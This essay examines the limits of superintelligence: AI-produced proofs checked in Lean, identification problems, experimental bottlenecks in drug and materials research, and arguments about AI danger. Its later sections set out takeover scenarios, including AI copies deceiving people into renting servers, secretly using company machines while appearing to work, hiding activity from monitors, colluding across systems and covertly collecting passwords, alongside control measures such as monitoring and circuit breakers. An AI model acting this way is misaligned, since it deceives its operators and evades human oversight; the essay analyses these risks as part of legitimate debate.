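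The third result came on 4 December, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about spheres in four dimensions. Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also forbids corners and creases during the stretching. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains that an "exotic" sphere matches the ordinary sphere by the looser standard but not by the stricter one. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four.

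In the main paper, the model constructed a family of candidates and calculated their Khovanov homology, a quantity that would match the ordinary sphere's if the candidates were smoothly equivalent to it. The paper reports that it doesn't match. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that the Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu found new ideas in the proof, which relies partly on his own work.

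### Why mathematics suits machines

OpenAI and Alpöge both used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before. A wrong proof wastes only computing time, so a machine can try a huge number of arguments without touching the outside world. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever a proof passes the check. Mathematics has many such verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably, and so does programming, because developers can run programs against tests. Yudkowsky said after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he feared that this included improving AI itself.

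Even in mathematics, people still have to check that the statement in the Lean code is the one mathematicians meant, because Lean confirms only that it follows from the axioms. For the Riemann hypothesis, Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that checkers confirmed the match, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated their work. For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres also takes a different route from the papers. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* notes that it proves exotic spheres exist but does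 not cover the papers' further results, including that there are infinitely many.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. People can still rely on the theorem, as they rely on a bridge without following the engineer's calculations.

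These results count against Kelly's claim, in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, that IQ is overrated for solving problems and that persistence and imagination often matter more. Machines can also supply the persistence, since 10,000 agents can work for 88 hours without getting bored. The results don't refute Kelly's main argument, which was about facts that someone has to observe.

### When two theories fit the same facts

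Le Verrier tried his method again in 1859. Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, and he concluded that an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, was pulling on it. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it, because the error was in Newton's theory. Einstein's theory explained the shift without a new planet.

Either an unseen planet or a change to the law of gravity could explain Mercury's orbit. More thought about the orbit could have given Le Verrier the idea of changing the law, but it couldn't have ruled out the planet. If anything, the discovery of Neptune made another planet look like the better guess. Astronomers needed a different kind of observation, which they got during solar eclipses. They found no planet near the Sun and, in 1919, measured starlight bending as Einstein had predicted.

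If two theories predict the same data, no reasoning about those data can show which is true, and more data of the same kind won't help. Economists call this an identification problem. Even in Yudkowsky's story, people study the first grid for ten years and are left with two theories they can't choose between until the second grid arrives.

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski state the problem precisely for missing data in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Suppose a pollster contacts a group of people, a share *p* of them reply, and a share *m* of those who reply support a candidate. We know nothing about those who don't reply, so true support could be anywhere from *pm*, if none of them support the candidate, to *pm* + (1 − *p*), if all of them do.

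Their example is an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted replied, and 54.4 percent of those who did supported Donald Trump. That is roughly 13 replies for every 1,000 people contacted, 7 of them for Trump. If the other 987 all opposed him, his support was 0.7 percent, and if they all supported him, it was 99.4 percent. Contacting a million people would not narrow the range if the same share replied.

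Nobody believes that Trump had 0.7 percent support, because we know a lot about American voters from other sources. If we assume that people who didn't reply differ from those who did by at most 5 percentage points, the range shrinks to between 49.5 and 59.3 percent. But that assumption has to be based on evidence, such as past election results or a follow-up survey of people who didn't reply. A superintelligence might know far more background facts than a pollster and combine them better, but it would still need evidence that bears on the people who didn't reply.

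Dominitz and Manski also predict that AI of the current kind won't be better than people at choosing credible assumptions. They note that machine-learning researchers usually just assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Their prediction is much less secure than the mathematics, because a language model can already suggest several assumptions and work out what follows from each. They also allow that a future form of AI might find an approach no human can imagine.

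Medicine has the same problem, because a doctor who gives a patient a drug never sees how that patient would have done without it. Patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who refuse it, so comparing the two groups can mislead however cleverly we analyse the records. A randomised trial solves this by letting chance decide who gets the drug. The trial provides information that the old records lack, but it takes time to run.

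### Drugs, materials and laboratories

AI has made drug design faster. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a molecule that blocks that protein, all in about 18 months. But the first evidence that the drug might help patients came years later. In a trial of 71 people, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Only 18 people received the highest dose, so larger trials still have to confirm the benefit.

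In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in clinical trials. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. Chemists know a lot about what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, so a machine has plenty to learn from. But often nobody knows whether blocking a particular protein will help patients until they try it.

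Later cases fit this pattern. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug it had found with AI for abnormal blood vessels in the brain, because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit. That same year, Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, designed with extensive computer modelling, succeeded in large final-stage trials. Doctors already knew that blocking the drug's target helps people with psoriasis, so the designers only had to find a better molecule. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug discovered by AI.

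Materials scientists have tried to speed up the experiments themselves. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days with hardly any human help. But people still had to check whether the results were right. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the lab had not made any new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken a known, disordered compound for a new, ordered one.

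A biological project had a clearer measure of success. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. The model chose what to try next, but it needed the results of six rounds of experiments on more than 36,000 mixtures to achieve this.

Engineering can go faster when a computer can do the testing. Genewein and colleagues mention improvements to chip circuits and faster ways of multiplying matrices among AI's achievements. Fusion reactor designs are harder to test by computer because no simulation yet captures everything that happens in the plasma and the reactor walls.

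### The returns to intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows an idea from economics. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence, and calls the answer its marginal returns. He lists five things that limit them:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and hardware takes time to build.
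- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a great intellect could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose constraints through laws, clinical trials and habits.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can get around.

Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He thinks the other factors will slow AI down a lot at first, but that it will gradually find ways around most of them.

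By Amdahl's law, a ten-year project that includes two years of experiments can become at most five times faster, even if a machine does the other eight years of thinking instantly. Greater intelligence could speed it up further only by reducing the time spent on experiments. Amodei's tenfold acceleration therefore requires everything except thinking to fit into a tenth of the original time.

Drug development requires much more than thinking. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, seven of them in trials and regulatory review. Doing the rest instantly would make the process only 1.7 times faster. A machine could also help by raising the share of drugs that succeed, since only about one in ten that enter trials reaches patients. If better thinking raised this to four in ten, the same number of trials would produce four times as many drugs, although each would take as long as before.

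Amodei argues that trials are also slow because most drugs do so little. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, partly because the benefit was so clear. But even a large effect may take a long time to appear. Finding out directly whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 75 takes at least 25 years, so a faster trial has to measure an earlier sign that predicts dementia.

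### Fewer and better experiments

The bottleneck arithmetic assumes the machine runs the same experiments as people would. A better mind might not need them all. If it needed only half, the ten-year project would take one year instead of two.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a certain microbe, and each test takes three months. Testing them one after another could take more than 250 years. A cleverer experimenter mixes half of the chemicals together, sees whether the microbe dies, and then repeats the process with whichever half must contain the lethal chemical. This takes ten tests, or two and a half years. An even cleverer one gives each chemical a ten-digit binary number and tests ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second contains every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the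 lethal chemical's number, so the experimenter can identify it after three months.

No intellect could do it with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests if all the chemicals were equally likely, because ten answers can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities. But a machine that knew enough chemistry to rule out all but 16 at the start would need only four tests. The example also overstates the value of cleverness, since real chemicals may interact and nobody can give a patient 512 drugs at once. Still, choosing experiments well can clearly save a great deal of time when the problem allows it.

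A machine could also find more in the results we already have. Biologists first noticed the repeated DNA sequences called CRISPR in bacteria in 1987, but no one showed how to turn the system into a general tool for cutting DNA until 2012. Amodei thinks many discoveries are delayed like this because few people are good enough to make them. Developing the CRISPR tool did take some laboratory work, so a superintelligence in 1987 could not have worked it out from the sequences alone. But it might have known which experiments to do first.

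### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Research seems to need more and more effort to keep up the same pace. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity for crops and medicine. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

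A rough model shows what this might mean for a huge artificial workforce. Suppose research becomes half as productive after every 13 years' worth of progress at today's pace. If research effort jumps to *S* times today's level and stays there for *t* years, total progress, counted in years at today's pace, is

13 × log₂(1 + 0.053 × *S* × *t*)

| Research effort | Progress in ten years |
|---|---|
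| Today's level | 8 years' worth |
| 10 times | 35 years' worth |
| 100 times | 75 years' worth |
| 1,000 times | 118 years' worth |

Each further tenfold increase in effort adds only about 43 years' worth of progress, so a thousandfold increase makes the decade only about twelve times as productive as usual. That would still be more than a century of progress in ten years, so diminishing returns don't rule out a forecast like Amodei's. But Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment, so a thousand times as many thinkers with the same laboratories would make less progress than this.

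Genewein and colleagues say the outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the effort that further progress requires, with both growing exponentially. They estimate that the computing available for AI, counting better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold each year. If useful research effort grew that fast, it would far more than offset a halving of research productivity every 13 years. But more computing does not supply more patients or colliders, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the two growth rates are hard to measure early on.

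### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they argue that how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, likewise suggests that AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

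The year's results in mathematics fit this description, but we can't tell from them how long the gap will last, because it has two possible causes. Developers may lack a good way to train models on tasks without a clear right answer. Better training methods could fix that, perhaps quite soon. Or the information needed to settle the question may not exist yet, in which case no training method will help until someone collects it.

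People can also turn some open-ended tasks into verifiable ones. Ginkgo's laboratory did this for protein production by letting GPT-5 propose a mixture and then receive a measurement of how much protein it produced. A reliable automated test for batteries or crop seeds would let AI systems train on those problems as they did on proofs, but only as fast as the batteries can be tested or the crops grow. Tax policy is much harder to treat this way, because nobody can test two different laws on the same country under the same conditions.

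## Does the argument that superintelligence is dangerous need a definition or unlimited powers?

A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it had to wait for experiments and often failed to persuade people or foresee events. People who warn about AI make at least three arguments, and only one depends on AI having nearly unlimited powers.

| What the argument assumes | What the AI must be able to do | Where critics can attack it |
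|---|---|---|
| Near-unlimited powers | Out-plan, out-invent and out-argue all of humanity | Limits on prediction, persuasion and experiment, and doubts about an intelligence explosion |
| Superiority in a few decisive fields | Beat every defender at something like hacking or weapons design | Defenders may have AI that is just as good |
| Human-level ability at scale | Do ordinary skilled work in enormous numbers | The copies may not act together, and people may keep resources from them |

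Bostrom's full-blown superintelligence, with all six superpowers, belongs in the top row. The middle row is enough for Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a machine with limitations of its own could still be far ahead of us where it matters. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues from the number of AIs alone in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. All three arguments also need a motive for an AI to turn against people, or for someone to use it against them, and no definition of intelligence can supply one.

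### An undefined danger

In a 2016 talk on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski complained of "wooly definitions". "General intelligence" can mean humanlike reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of people or an ability to predict the future. Without a definition, he argued, we don't even know whether intelligence is a quantity that can be maximised. He compared the study of AI risk to string theory, because in both, people could build elaborate theories from first principles but couldn't test them with the technology of the time.

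Cegłowski began the talk with a worry from 1945, when someone at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. That is a problem for people who predict disaster, but it also means that anyone who wants to reassure us can't calculate a margin of safety.

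There is still confusion over terms. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) finds definitions of AGI "all over the map", from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of life. Without an agreed definition, a forecaster can always say that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people made fire long before they understood combustion, and that a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. Engineers can likewise build intelligent machines, and those machines can do harm, without anyone having a theory of intelligence. They treat "intelligence" as a label for something we observe but don't yet understand. Humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, so the word evidently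 names some difference between them.

The analogy counters the claim that an undefined thing can't hurt us, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is possible or near. People who knew no chemistry had seen fires and could agree on whether a house was burning, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The Nobel Prizes are evidence of a gap between two existing species, but not of how large a gap could exist above us.

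A better answer to Cegłowski is to break the danger into testable abilities. Researchers can check whether a model breaks into a well-defended network, copies itself to another computer or hides what it is doing from a monitor. Nobody could safely test whether an AI can overpower humanity, but someone who thinks it can't should be able to say which of these steps it would fail at. This approach helps least with the argument from near-unlimited powers, because its defenders can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way no human had thought of.

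### What vague warnings do to policy

Even if the danger is real, vague warnings about it could lead to bad policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) feared that a focus on superintelligence would draw attention away from privacy, bias and unreliable products. In 2023, for example, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered only models more powerful than any then available, so the commitments largely didn't apply to products the companies were already selling.

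O'Shaughnessy also thought the fear could justify measures that do more harm than good, such as licences for training advanced models, which small companies would struggle to obtain. It could also exclude people from the debate. When governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they discuss it in bodies such as the G7, where civil-rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, makes a harsher version of this criticism. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that company heads who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them raise money and avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, software already times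 the movements of warehouse workers, and content moderators suffer trauma from the material they review to train AI. O'Sullivan notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, which is soon enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to the promise.

These are good reasons to distrust company heads who talk about superintelligence, but they don't show whether the danger is real. A tobacco company and a cancer charity can both have motives for what they say about smoking, and we still have to study what smoking does to the lungs. Many of the people who warn about superintelligence also want to ban it, which would hardly help the companies. O'Sullivan himself suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements should limit the most dangerous research,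 which is much the same as what people who fear an AI takeover ask for.

O'Shaughnessy's doubts about the technology have held up less well than his advice. He thought that adding data and computing power might soon stop improving models, and that humans were still doing the important work behind discoveries credited to AI. The mathematical results of 2026 make both views much harder to defend.

In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments, with 10,800 people, on whether talk of catastrophe distracts from AI's immediate harms. Headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the idea that the public can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. But legislators have limited time, so O'Shaughnessy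 could still be right about them.

Lawmakers could avoid much of the trouble over definitions by regulating particular AI abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. O'Shaughnessy says AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to pose serious policy problems, and Karnofsky's argument from numbers relies on the same idea.

### Doubts about explosive growth

The argument from near-unlimited powers usually relies on an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks defenders of this claim have not supported the growth it requires. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, slow steps such as building hardware hold up the faster ones, and physics sets limits. Huge increases in computing power have also often produced modest gains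 in performance. In chess, for example, ratings rose roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. If each generation of machines designs one that is 10 percent better than itself, the machines are 117 times as good as the first after 50 generations. But if each improvement is only half as large as the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the machines never become more than about 21 percent better than the first. Thorstad objects that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to expect the first pattern.

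The lack of a definition does weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion, because "orders of magnitude" more intelligent means little without a unit of intelligence. Its defenders would do better to predict a change in something measurable, such as the time AI research takes to reach a given result.

Thorstad shows that the case for an explosion is weak, but not that one won't happen. Research could still speed up enormously despite diminishing returns, as the rough model of research productivity suggested. The other two arguments don't need an explosion, because people could build a machine that out-hacks every defender, or a very large number of ordinary machines, through years of steady engineering. Slower growth would, however, give people more time to notice the danger and prepare.

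### Long plans in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that this would make it a better ruler. They divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. Engineers can test the design of a bridge before anyone drives over it, but nobody can test a ten-year strategy for a country without carrying it out. They expect AI to excel at work that can be judged quickly and to have little advantage at work that takes years to judge.

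Their main reason is that noise makes forecasts less accurate the further ahead they go. Eventually the most sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb, so a brilliant planner gains little from planning far ahead. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and luck limits even the best planner to a 90 percent chance of success at each. The whole plan will work about 12 percent of the time.

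They support this with Swedish men's scores on military entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. This evidence is fairly weak because the other Swedish study of chief executives found no such gap between them and doctors, and because voters and boards choose leaders for many reasons besides how well they plan.

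A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one winning strategy. That would not be enough if chance could ruin the strategy, but an AI could change its plan along the way. If it could retry each of the 20 steps once after a failure, its chance at each step would rise to 99 percent and its chance of completing all of them to about 82 percent. In an unpredictable world, an agent that reacts quickly and survives its failures can do well without seeing far ahead. A takeover attempt would be harder to keep secret after several failures, so retries help most with steps that look innocent, such as earning money.

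Barak and Edelman also think comparing AI with unaided humans is a mistake. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. If AI's advantage lies mainly in engineering, the firm with the human at the top should compete well. They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would face people with equally good tools. Those tools, they argue, could be AI systems with only short-term goals, which would have no reason to join a rebellion.

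This depends on whether short-term tools stay competitive. Barak and Edelman pointed out that training an AI on long tasks is hard because the AI rarely succeeds, and so rarely gets a useful signal. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a 100-step attempt succeeds 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step attempt succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. Developers have made progress since then. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, but a computer could check their answer, which it couldn't do for a strategy for running a country.

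Noise is a strong objection to the idea of an AI that wins by foreseeing everything, but it hardly affects the case for an AI that is superior in one decisive field. Even Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking and technical research. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Defenders can also use such models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write far more software with proofs of its security. The balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on who gets the best models first and how quickly organizations install fixes, which can take much longer than finding the flaw.

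### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose to stop talking about intelligence and focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Henrich, they attribute human power mainly to accumulated knowledge and tools. They consider AI another such tool, so they think we should compare it with people who use it. In their view, AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help.

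Chess is an exception, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, because a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than let the program choose every move. They expect few important tasks to become like chess, and they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. AI systems have since roughly matched the best human forecasters, and persuasion experiments have tested only small sacrifices, so neither prediction has clearly failed. But if many more fields become like chess, people will add little to the machines they are supposed to direct.

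Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of AI as a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to align its goals with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining that power. They recommend giving each system access only to what its job requires, auditing and monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong.

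This is a useful correction to anyone who treats intelligence and power as the same thing. It matters for all three arguments, since even a brilliant hacker needs a connection to the network. It also assumes that people will keep restricting access when that is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they will, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than its more aggressive rival, Cruise. But a crash is easy to see and to blame on someone, while an AI that did its job well and secretly collected passwords would look profitable until it used them.

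People may also hand over power willingly. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. Executives who always accepted the AI's advice would lose most of their control over the company, even if they kept the title. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, although weapons are the most direct way to turn capability into power.

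The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tool use and intelligence* accepts that human power comes largely from tools and knowledge, and asks whether an AI could acquire them. Tools that need a body and skills that nobody has written down would be the hardest to acquire, though the AI might coerce people into supplying them. The question is then whether a given system could get access to particular resources, which people can investigate.

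Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's aims conflict disastrously with ours, a "speculative" risk. They mean that further research could show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out a collision. The comparison also shows why a speculative risk can deserve attention, since astronomers got those measurements by watching the asteroid closely.

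The policies that people favour depend on which danger they expect. Restricting the most capable models to a few companies or governments might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in those organisations. Sharing models widely would spread that power and help defenders, but could make a dangerous system impossible to recall. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer wide access and stronger defences because they worry more about people misusing AI than about AI taking over.

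### Ordinary abilities in large numbers

Karnofsky's argument avoids most of the objections to superintelligence because his AI is no cleverer than a skilled person working from home. It relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. A company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run many copies, and the number is

copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

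Suppose training takes 10^30 operations and each copy uses 10^14 a second. A copy then uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year, so the company could run about 300 million copies for a year with as many operations as training took. Karnofsky, using another researcher's estimates of what human-level AI would require, also arrived at several hundred million. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers.

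We don't need a definition of superintelligence to see why such a population might be dangerous if it were hostile. Chaos and slow experiments don't protect us much, because human armies and companies face the same limits and still defeat their rivals. The estimate is uncertain, since there would be fewer copies if each one needed more computing, and 300 million workers would waste a lot of time waiting for one another.

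Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might not stop the copies. They could get people to rent servers for them, through payment or deception, or secretly use a company's machines while appearing to do their assigned work. With a safe base, they could recruit more allies and build weapons. He says these steps are speculative, and access controls of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend could block some of them.

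Karnofsky also considers the objection that no single group can dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. He answers that this balance won't help if the AI systems, including the ones people rely on for defence, have different goals from ours and cooperate with one another. Barak and Edelman's two firms look much less evenly matched if the human executive's AI engineers are secretly working for the other firm.

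Cooperation on that scale is the least certain part of his argument. He assumes it in order to ask what would happen next. Copies of one model might cooperate easily because they have the same goals, but they might also share a habit of obeying their users. Models from rival companies might have little in common. Researchers can look for secret cooperation among existing models without first deciding whether any of them is superintelligent.
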